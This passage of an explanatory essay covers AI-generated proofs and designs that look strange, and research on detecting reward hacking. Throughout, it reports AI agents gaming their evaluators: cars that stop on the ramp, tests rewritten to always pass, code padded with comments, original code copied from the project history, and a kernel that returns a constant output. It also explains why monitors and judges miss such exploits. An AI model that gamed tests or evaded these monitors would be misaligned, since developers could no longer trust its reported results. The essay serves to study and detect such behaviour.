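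In some cases, a reassuring label caused more trouble than bad writing. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with checked code might easily have assumed that the code verified the main result.

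A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The theorem in Lean can be correct while the written proof contains unchecked errors. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written version of the Riemann proof.

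### How much of the length was needed

Alpöge expected that others would soon simplify his argument massively. He also suspected that he had made some strange and inefficient choices in it. The padding was visible in the prose version, whose first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½.

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem did not use. Jay reports that this would have removed at most 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. So almost all of the extra code was needed for this particular version of the argument, unlike the junk code in evolved programs, which does nothing. The final steps took up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools for them, including whole mathematical theories that Mathlib had never contained.

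Rewriting shortened the proof far more than deleting had. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein checked it the next day. The new version proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build it in an hour or two.

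More than 99% of the proof's length had therefore been unnecessary, and it took five days to find this out. The proof looked monstrous mostly because of how Claude and Alpöge had first written it.

The short version is still hard to read. By Jay's rough conversion, 76,000 lines correspond to nearly 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Sernau's team also made an edition for human readers, which includes explanations and is about four times as long. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that he takes from the Lean code without proving them in prose.

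The idea itself is also strange. Alpöge's argument derives from a method by the mathematician Stepanov, which uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at certain points, in the way that x² equals zero twice at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating the effect with a chain of theta lifts, which are standard operations for carrying information from one system of symmetries to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the whole event to Move 37, and the comparison fits this step best.

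A human proof of normal length would have been useful for comparison, and for a few hours one seemed to exist. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026) published, in *Hurried Announcement*, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo, a young mathematician at Stanford, had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been checking it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. According to IANS (2026), he said the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. Conrad describes the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", and Mowshowitz reported on 25 November that Masullo considers it far from ready.

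Masullo may still repair his draft, but for now it is not evidence that a 940-page proof exists. It looked far more like a normal proof than Alpöge's code did, and an eminent expert had found it promising. People found its problems so quickly because they could read it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a cleaner comparison. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions can be true. A computer can try every combination of true and false, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra variable. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked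 Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

In both cases the first valid proof was more complicated than it needed to be. A reward for validity does not favor simpler proofs. This explains some of the strangeness without any exploit, though whether superhuman solutions have to look strange at all is a wider question.

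### A proof that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must establish that a theorem is true and also be something mathematicians can share, understand and learn from. On this view, Alpöge's code does not count as a proof, which is why they put the word in quotation marks.

They argue that proof is special because anyone with enough training can in principle check for themselves that a theorem holds, whereas believing a scientific result usually requires trusting somebody's observations. Informal proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but they still work because other mathematicians understand the ideas well enough to find and repair the faults. With 17 million lines of Lean, people have to trust the checkers instead.

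One reply is that mathematicians already take a great deal on trust, including, as De Toffoli and Duede concede, results from fields outside their own expertise. The proof is also now short enough for anyone to run the checkers at home. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that running a checker is not the same as seeing why a theorem is true, and few mathematicians seem to disagree. Aaronson wrote that they "won't be satisfied" with the code and that it will take years to distil the ideas. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them and places the Riemann proof last.

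The disagreement is about the intended goal. If the goal was to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, Alpöge's proof is a solution. But if it was to understand the prime numbers better, Lean's kernel was never a suitable evaluator, because it accepts a correct proof even if nobody learns anything from it. A proof could then pass Lean and still fail, much as Thompson's circuit could score highly and still be useless to a manufacturer.

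The word "proof" may be worth arguing over, but the theorem is true either way. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold unconditionally. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's code with an older Lean proof to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. That result also passed the checks, and the volunteers did not need to understand the 17 million lines to get it.

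## Detector and protein designs that scored well in a model

Lean's kernel can settle whether a proof is valid, but a new instrument or protein has to be made and tested to find out whether it works. This is slow and expensive, so designers first score their candidates in a model. Some models are simulations, which calculate a design's behaviour from physical equations. Others are learned models, such as neural networks, which predict it from patterns in past examples. AI systems have found strange, high-scoring designs with both kinds of model.

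### Layouts for a gravitational-wave detector

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time produced by events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO detects them with laser light that bounces back and forth along two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, and the difference shows up when the light from the two arms recombines.

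In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for better detector layouts. They gave it a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides a beam) surrounded by four other mirrors. A perfectly transparent mirror is equivalent to no mirror, so Urania could in effect add or remove parts just by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 numbers to set, including laser powers, distances and mirror masses.

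The scores came from Finesse, a simulator that gravitational-wave physicists also use for their own designs. In essence, Urania minimised

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log S(f_i) + \text{penalties},$$

where S(f) is the smallest relative change in length that the detector can register at frequency f. The penalties apply when too much light would hit a mirror or the light sensor. Urania also had to respect the limits assumed for Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, such as a maximum length of 4 km. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

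It produced more than 50 layouts that beat Voyager in the simulator. The physicists first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each type of signal, so a better score had to come from a better layout. The largest gains in sensitivity ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 times, depending on the signal. For the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, the average gain was 4.1 times. A detector that can detect events 4.1 times as far away covers about 4.1³, or 69, times as much space, so it could record about 69 times as many events. The group's web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, gives a lower figure of about 50.

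Rana Adhikari, who once led the team that optimised LIGO, estimated in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the existing observatory would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its designers had known these ideas. The much larger figures are for particular frequency bands and compare the new layouts with Voyager.

### Why the layouts looked wrong

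Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs "looked like alien things" and had no sense of symmetry or beauty. He said he would have called one ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

Some of the strangeness came from useless parts. Urania's loss does not penalise a mirror that does nothing, so such parts can remain, like the fin on Krcah's swimming creature. To remove them, the physicists made each component in turn fully transparent or fully reflecting, and kept the change if the sensitivity barely fell. This removed most of the lasers.

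Understanding what was left took months. In the layout for general use, the light passes through an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the sensor. Adhikari's team realised that this probably relied on theoretical work that Russian physicists had done decades earlier and nobody had pursued experimentally. Light pushes unevenly on the mirrors, which adds noise, but the light itself carries the same unevenness, so a suitable filter can make the two largely cancel.

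Most of the layouts the team examined also send laser light into the arms from the side, instead of splitting one beam at the corner. A detector with this odd-looking arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does, and Krenn and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a proposal that the physicist Ronald Drever published in 1983. The layout for supernovae uses the pressure of light on two 10-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The physicists consider this a new generalisation of a known effect.

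These explanations are better evidence than the scores, because a physicist can check the reasoning without trusting Urania or Finesse. However, they do not account for the full predicted gain. Krenn and colleagues gave up half the sensitivity to get a version of the neutron-star layout that they could explain. If that loss applies across the whole band, the simplified detector would cover about nine times as much space as Voyager, instead of 69 times.

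### What the simulation left out

Nobody has built any of these detectors, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity. Their performance has only been predicted, whereas engineers measured the performance of NASA's evolved antenna before it flew.

Urania exploited its evaluator during development. The loss depends on S only at the chosen frequencies, and when the physicists chose too few, Urania placed a very narrow resonance exactly at each one. Such a detector would score well but miss signals at the frequencies in between. The equations were correct, but the program was evaluating them at too few points, so the physicists used 100 frequencies.

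A less obvious problem was that the main search ignored thermal noise, which arises when the atoms in a mirror's coating jiggle and blur the measurement. Some of the simplified layouts had very short cavities between mirrors, and the physicists calculated that their thermal noise was unacceptably high. They reduced it by raising the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimising the layouts again. Even so, the layout for general use needs better coatings than Voyager's to get its full advantage at low frequencies. The group's web page lists other effects that the score still omits, such as the thermal motion of the mirrors' suspensions and the difficulty of keeping everything aligned.

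Krenn and colleagues also tested whether small manufacturing errors would ruin the layouts. They changed all the parameters at random by about one part in 1,000, then retuned the ones an operator could adjust. The layouts lost some sensitivity, but the team did not consider the loss unreasonable.

A much smaller experiment designed by software has been built. Krenn's group used a program called PyTheus to look for a simpler way to entangle two particles that have never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. The design was unrecognisable, and Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that the experiment worked.

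The search programs have improved faster than the testing. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to choose starting points for detector designs and to rewrite the search algorithm. On eight layouts not used in development, their system reached an average loss of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best conventional algorithm. These results also come only from a simulator. Stronger *optimisation pressure*, meaning a harder search for a high score, makes any omission in the simulator more likely to matter.

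### Proteins that folded only in the prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and gives the prediction a confidence score. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used it to invent proteins. They started from a random sequence, made random changes, and favoured changes that increased the confidence score and the symmetry of the predicted shape. Within a few hundred steps, a successful run usually produced a sequence that AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence would form a symmetrical assembly of identical chains.

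The team chose 150 of these sequences and put the corresponding genes into bacteria. Almost none produced a significant amount of dissolved protein. Of the few that dissolved a little, none had both the expected size and structure.

Wicky and colleagues suspected that their search had overfitted to AlphaFold2, finding sequences that received confident predictions but had unrealistic physical properties. This is plausible because AlphaFold2 was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, which archives those that scientists have managed to determine. A chain that clumps together or never settles into a shape is unlikely to be in the archive, so AlphaFold2 had little chance to learn what such failures look like.

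A protein that doesn't dissolve might still have folded as predicted under other conditions, so the laboratory failures alone don't prove that AlphaFold2 was wrong. But the team also ran the sequences through another structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, which gave most of them low confidence scores. That suggests the high scores came from peculiarities of AlphaFold2.

### The same shapes with new sequences

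ProteinMPNN is a neural network that works in the opposite direction from AlphaFold2. Given the path of a protein's backbone, it proposes sequences that should fold that way. Wicky and colleagues kept the shapes from their search, threw away the sequences, and used ProteinMPNN to generate 24 to 48 new ones for each shape. This time they used AlphaFold2 only to check the results.

The bacteria produced 71 of the 96 new designs the team tested (74%) in large amounts. Fifty (52%) were about the expected size, and a more precise measurement confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21 (22%). The median yield was 247 milligrams per litre, compared with 9 for the original sequences. The crystal structures of seven designs typically matched the predictions to within 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, the companion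 paper by ProteinMPNN's developers, includes this rescue among several tests in which the network replaced the sequences of failed designs.

The shapes had therefore been sound, although many were very strange. The typical assembly scored 0.57 for similarity to its closest known relative, on a scale where 1 means identical and a score below 0.5 usually means a different fold. One giant ring, whose structure the team confirmed with an electron microscope, scored 0.41. A reviewer who rejected unfamiliar shapes would have rejected the part of the design that was good.

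Comparing the sequences with natural ones would not have helped much either, because the working designs had no recognisable natural relatives. Successes and failures both looked strange by these measures, so the likelihood ratio was probably close to 1. RoseTTAFold2's confidence was much more informative, since it was low for most of the original sequences and high for almost all of the new ones. However, about a quarter of the new sequences produced little protein, and the confidence scores could not identify them.

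### Molecules that scored too well

Drug designers had met similar problems with small molecules. In *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018), an unconstrained search increased a standard score roughly tenfold, but the molecules did not look like realistic candidates for anything useful. Even when the researchers penalised distance from the original model's output, the search tended to raise the score by repeatedly adding carbon rings.

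Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether such programs were exploiting the models that scored their molecules. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe the experiment in detail in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. Renz and colleagues divided molecules that chemists had tested for activity against a particular protein into two halves. They trained one model on the first half, and a generator searched for molecules that this model rated as active. They also trained two control models, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. If the generator was finding truly active molecules, all three scores should have risen together. Instead, the control scores ended up far below the one the generator was maximising, and sometimes they fell.

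Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of a single model. Langevin and colleagues found a problem with this argument, because the three models already gave different scores to ordinary molecules from the same data. In one dataset, the first model's highest scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, but the model trained on the other half scored those molecules below 0.2. A generator could therefore have produced the same gap in scores without exploiting anything. The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules each, at most 140 of them active. On two tasks where the models agreed from the start, the gap almost disappeared.

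This reply weakens the best-known evidence from the 2019 experiment, but Langevin and colleagues do not claim to rule out exploitation. They also found that one generator still produced very odd molecules on the two tasks where the models agreed. Some had repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms, which a chemist would not want in a drug. The control models could not reveal this problem because they all learned to predict activity from the same kind of data, and a useful drug must also be stable and possible to make. In this case, the chemists' sense that something looked wrong was more informative than the models' agreement.

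### Why distance from the data matters more for a learned model

A learned model extrapolates when a design is unlike anything in its training data, so its errors on such designs tend to be larger. A search for the highest score then favours the designs that the model overrates, just as KataGo built rings that its network overrated.

Suppose that a search uses a model to score 1,000 familiar designs and 1,000 strange ones, all equally good, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point for familiar designs and 3 points for strange ones. On average, the highest score among the familiar designs will be about 3.2 points too high, and the highest among the strange designs about 9.7 points too high. The top-scoring design overall will almost certainly be strange, although it is no better than the rest. If the errors were equally large in both groups, the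 winner would be just as likely to be familiar.

A good physics simulation is closer to this second case. The equations for light and mirrors are not derived from a collection of human designs, so they apply just as well to a layout nobody has drawn before. If a layout is unfamiliar, that is weaker evidence of a fault in Finesse than a molecule's distance from the training data is of a fault in a learned model. But unfamiliarity can still be informative when people have avoided a type of design for reasons the simulation omits. The short cavities were an example, since an experienced designer might have been wary of their thermal noise.

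This advantage depends on how accurate the equations are and how well they are programmed. The simulators Karl Sims and others used for their creatures could contain bugs, and some scientific calculations are only rough approximations. Docking software, for example, roughly estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), researchers optimised docking scores alone and got greasy molecules, which dissolve poorly and tend to stick to many different proteins. They had expected this because docking scores are known to be easy to exploit.

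For a learned model, the measure of distance must be relevant to the model's errors. The protein shapes were far from anything in the Protein Data Bank, yet AlphaFold2 predicted many of them accurately. The original sequences failed for some other reason, which comparisons with known proteins did not reveal.

How much the search has optimised against the model also matters. Wicky and colleagues point out that their original method ran AlphaFold2 hundreds of times for each sequence, while the later check needed only a few dozen predictions per shape. Other researchers have used AlphaFold2 only to choose among proteins that different software had designed to bind to a target. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, this increased the success rate by between 8 and 30 times. AlphaFold2 can thus be a poor evaluator of designs optimised against it and still be useful for filtering other designs.

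A learned model can be useful far from its training data if something more reliable corrects it. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator Finesse, using a million random layouts. Fewer than 5% of these kept the light within safe limits, and their quality was very low. In each of five rounds, the researchers searched for layouts that the network scored highly, checked about a million of them in Finesse, and added the results to the training data. Even the first network led to valid layouts far more sensitive than any it had trained on. For the largest grid, the whole process took about 26 hours, and its best layout was about 200 times as sensitive as the best from five days of direct search with Finesse.

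Protein designers do not have an equally fast and reliable simulator, so they have to make the proteins to test their designs. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering*, a review from December 2025, reports that even the best protein language models often assign high confidence to sequences that do not fold in the laboratory.

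## Experiments that use distance from a trusted system to detect exploits

Comparing the protein designs with natural proteins did not separate the designs that worked from those that failed. Machine-learning researchers have tested other measures of strangeness more systematically. They collect many solutions, label the exploits, and check whether the exploits are further than the other solutions from some reference. These collections include ordinary solutions, which are mostly missing from the anecdotes about evolution.

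### Cars that stayed on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced the first benchmark of this kind. In one of its simulations, cars join a highway from a ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a neural network controls the acceleration of a few others. The intended goal was a short average journey time, but the network's reward was the average speed of all the cars.

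Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the highway. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck and the average journey took much longer.

The change came suddenly as the networks got larger, so engineers who extrapolated from small networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues wanted a detector that worked without measuring the intended goal, which may be hard to observe outside a simulator. Their trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network whose results were acceptable but not the best possible.

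### Comparing two policies step by step

The detector runs the unknown policy in the simulator. At regular intervals it takes the situation that this policy has reached and calculates how likely each of the two policies would be to take each possible action there. If P stands for the unknown policy's probabilities, Q for the trusted policy's, and M for the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

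$$JSD(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M),$$

where KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over actions drawn from P. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. In another of the simulations, a policy decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the restrictions during an epidemic. If the trusted policy would tighten them with a probability of 10% and otherwise keep them, while the unknown policy would tighten them with a probability of 90%, the distance for that day is 0.53. The detector averages these distances over the whole run, and a high average counts as a sign of an exploit.

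Pan and colleagues also tried the Hellinger distance, a similar measure, and in one version replaced the average with the range, the gap between a run's largest and smallest distances. They scored each detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen exploit gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen acceptable policy. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

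| Task | Policies (exploits) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed rewarded instead of short journeys | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
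| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the third task, the one with the stopped cars, the average Jensen–Shannon distance did barely better than guessing, although anyone watching the ramp would have noticed the problem. This may be because the trusted network for this task had only four hidden units, so acceptable larger networks may also have driven quite differently from it.

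In the epidemic task, larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count it as an exploit because the intended goal included limiting political backlash, and the public may resent restrictions it sees no reason for. Such a policy might differ sharply from the trusted one on a few early days and hardly at all later, which would explain why the range detected it and the average did not.

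These percentages are based on very few policies. The first task has seven exploits and three acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs. The detector ranked 17 of them correctly, and one more mistake would have lowered its AUROC by almost five points. A single author labelled the policies by their true reward, and leaving out the ambiguous ones probably made detection easier.

An AUROC can be turned into a likelihood ratio with some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the distances of exploits and of acceptable policies follow bell curves of equal width, and an alarm goes off above a distance that 10% of acceptable policies exceed. With an AUROC of 81%, the alarm goes off for about 48% of exploits, so the likelihood ratio is nearly 5. If 10% of all policies are exploits, an alarm raises the probability of an exploit to about 35%. With an AUROC of 52.7%, the ratio is about 1.2 and the probability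 rises only to 12%.

The benchmark also tests the idea incompletely, because nobody selected the acceptable policies for being unusually good. A network that found a much better way to merge would have to drive differently from a merely adequate trusted policy, so the detector might well flag it.

Comparing actions can miss exploits too, because small differences at each step add up. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from an insulin treatment simulator, where policies with similar action probabilities produced vastly different blood glucose levels. Comparing how often the policies reach each situation avoids this problem.

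### Outliers inside a reward model

Developers of chatbots often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model, for example by padding its answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looked for such exploits by measuring how far the chatbot's responses were from those it gave before this training.

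Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers. Its training rewards it for keeping information that predicts human preferences and for discarding everything else. The researchers then calculate the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)},$$

where s is the list of numbers for the new response, μ is the average list for the original chatbot's responses, and Σ records how much those responses vary and which numbers tend to vary together. If the list had only one number, D would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. A small departure can therefore count for a lot if ordinary responses hardly ever vary in that direction. A response is an outlier if, by the researchers' statistical model, fewer than 1% of the original chatbot's responses would be as far away.

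Miao and colleagues tested four language models on 15 datasets. The responses labelled as exploits formed a distinct group far from the original models' responses, while the trained models' other responses stayed close to them. The share of outliers was low early in training and later rose sharply.

The result is partly circular because of how the researchers labelled the exploits. They gave GPT-4 a list of behaviours known from the literature, such as excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text, and it labelled the responses that matched. Much of that list describes text unlike a normal answer, so it is not very surprising that the labelled responses were unlike normal answers too. An exploit that read like a good, ordinary response would probably have been labelled as normal. If it was also close to the original responses, the researchers would have counted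 it as a success for the method.

The researchers also adjusted the measure in ways that favour the result. They added a processing step that makes exploits easier to distinguish as outliers, and they removed the most unusual of the original responses before calculating what was normal. With a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits. Even with InfoRM, two simpler distance measures did not separate the groups.

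Still, the finding is only partly circular, because InfoRM learned from human preferences rather than labelled exploits, and the pattern also appeared on datasets it was not trained on. The finding is good evidence that a suitable measure can make familiar exploits stand out, but only weak evidence that unfamiliar ones would stand out too.

Other researchers have looked for strangeness in a model's internal activity, with equally uneven results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports average AUROCs for detectors applied to two language models. For the Mistral model, the average was 92% on subtraction problems but 49% on judging a text's sentiment. On a set of questions about population, it was 91% for the Mistral model and 49% for the Meta model. A detector that works well on one model and task may do no better than chance on another.

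### Judging code runs side by side

AI agents that write software leave long records of the files they read, the commands they run and the changes they make. Engineers can ask a language model to judge whether a record contains an exploit. *Benchmark​ing Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether these models judge better when they can compare several records. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 records, 268 of which include an exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records to imitate real coding sessions, and three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth of the original set.

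The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it saw several together. The detection rate is a macro F1 score, which averages the results for exploits and honest runs and takes wrongly flagged honest runs into account, so it is not the share of exploits caught. On the full set of records, a judge that flagged no honest runs and caught only one exploit in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this when it judged records singly, flagging no honest runs but missing many exploits. It also gained the most from seeing records together, improving by 34 points in groups of ten.

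Comparison may have helped by showing the judges what normal work looks like. An exploit would then stand out less in a group where most records contain one, and the judges did identify the type of exploit less accurately when 25% of the records were honest than when 90% were.

Part of the gain may be an artifact of the judge's instructions. The published version tells the judge to compare several records and find the outliers. If Deshpande and colleagues used the same instructions for single records, those judges had nothing to compare and may have been less likely to flag a record.

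The judges' success also depended heavily on the kind of exploit. They were fairly good at classifying mechanical ones, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. They did much worse when they had to understand the task's purpose, for example when an agent padded its code with comments to look more thorough. They sometimes cleared an agent because the user in the record had accepted its work, and they sometimes mistook an exploit for poor engineering.

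Claude wrote TRACE's records on request, so the benchmark cannot show how common exploits are in real work or how agents usually commit them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark, HackBench, to test judges of automated research. HackBench uses records from real agents, some with natural exploits and some with synthetic ones, and marks the individual commands involved in each exploit.

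### An ordinary command that stood out

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses other AI agents as the reference. Its tool summarises each action an agent takes, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights the areas where one group of agents has more actions than the others. A person then looks at a few actions from each highlighted area and decides whether they are exploits.

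Zhong and colleagues used it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that was removed from a project. The model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for how often it looked at the project's history. The benchmark's makers had left the history available, so the agent could find the original code there and copy it. After they removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

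Programmers often read a project's history, so the command looks normal. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar exploit from another benchmark, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit. The behaviour was strange compared with what other agents did on the same test, but normal for programmers.

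The map also saved reviewers time. On three benchmarks, reviewers who followed the tool's suggested order would reach the first exploit after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. These figures measure how quickly a reviewer finds an existing exploit, not what share of the highlighted actions are exploits. Zhong and colleagues say that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy. If all the agents used the same exploit equally often, the map would not highlight it.

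### How far, but not which way

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to these methods. Developers often track how far a chatbot has moved from its starting point using KL divergence, which combines the changes in its word probabilities into one number. The survey calls this number "oblivious to the semantic direction" of the change. A chatbot can learn to flatter its users by changing a few word choices, so a serious exploit may add very little to the distance.

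The objection also applies to solutions that are far from the trusted policy. Suppose that policy merges clumsily. A car that merges smoothly and a car that stops on the ramp both accelerate differently from the trusted one and could be equally far from it, so distance alone cannot show which is the improvement.

This objection applies to any measure that reduces a change to a single distance. Distance is still good evidence of an exploit on tasks where most large departures from the trusted policy are exploits, and Pan and colleagues' best results may come from such tasks. But a detector's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on the next, because large departures may more often be improvements there.

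Some newer methods try to measure direction as well. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, start with two responses to the same question, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Inside the reward model, each response is a point, and an arrow from the rejected response to the preferred one shows roughly which way people want answers to move. A second arrow runs from the rejected response to the new one. The suspicion score is

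$$S = (1 - C)\,G,$$

where C measures how closely the two arrows agree, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and G measures how far the new response's reward exceeds the preferred one's. The score is high only if a response beats the preferred one and gets there by moving in a different direction.

Beigi and colleagues used this score to choose examples for training a detector, while a second model searched for exploits that the detector would miss. When they used the detector to reduce the reward for suspected exploits in a coding task, the share of solutions that gamed the tests fell from 57% to 18% for one language model, which also solved slightly more problems. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the score contributed. The score could also penalize good answers of a kind that people had never seen, since these might not move in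 the direction of people's past preferences.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) check each new training experience before the agent learns from it. Their method predicts how the agent would behave if it learned from the experience and how it would behave if it did not. It scores both predictions by what the agent learned to value from earlier, exploit-free experience, and discards the new experience if learning from it would lower the score.

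They illustrate this with a simple game in which the agent should push a box upwards, but one cell gives an unearned bonus. In one version, an agent that keeps collecting the bonus pushes the box down, and the method rejects experiences that lead to this. In another version, the agent can collect the bonus and still push the box up, and the method accepts all experiences. The bonus is equally unfamiliar in both versions, so the agent could not have used its strangeness to tell when collecting it was harmful. The method requires exploit-free experience to begin with, and its predictions are only as good as the values the agent has learned.

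### Changing the solution and watching its score

Stress tests look for exploits without using a trusted system. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, alter a solution in a controlled way and measure how its score changes. Some alterations affect only features that should not matter, such as formatting, while others damage the content. If reformatting an answer lowers its score a lot but spoiling its argument lowers it only a little, the high score came mostly from the formatting. They also check that supposedly harmless alterations have not changed the answer's meaning.

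Judged against human labels, the test caught 81.7% of the exploits in 2,156 runs by reinforcement-learning agents across 15 simulated environments, and 78.4% of the runs it flagged were exploits. For 1,200 responses from language models, the figures were 78.6% and 74.2%. Warning signs also appeared before the quality of the language models' work declined.

The strength of this evidence depends on what share of the runs were exploits. If half of the 2,156 runs were exploits, the likelihood ratio for a flagged run would be about 3.6. If only a fifth were, it would be nearly 15, because the test would have had to avoid many more false alarms to reach the same accuracy.

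Testers have to decide in advance which alterations should be harmless, and Shihab and colleagues found that this has to be done separately for each domain. An exploit will pass the test if it relies on a feature that nobody thought to alter. A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Thompson's circuit performed worse when he heated it, which showed that the design was fragile but not that the original score was false.

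Such a test would distinguish two of the programs described earlier. Deleting any instruction from AlphaDev's odd-looking routine for three items would stop it from sorting correctly. But the GPU kernel with the constant output would still pass if an engineer deleted its whole careful-looking calculation, because its score never depended on that code.

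## Whether a superhuman solution has to look strange

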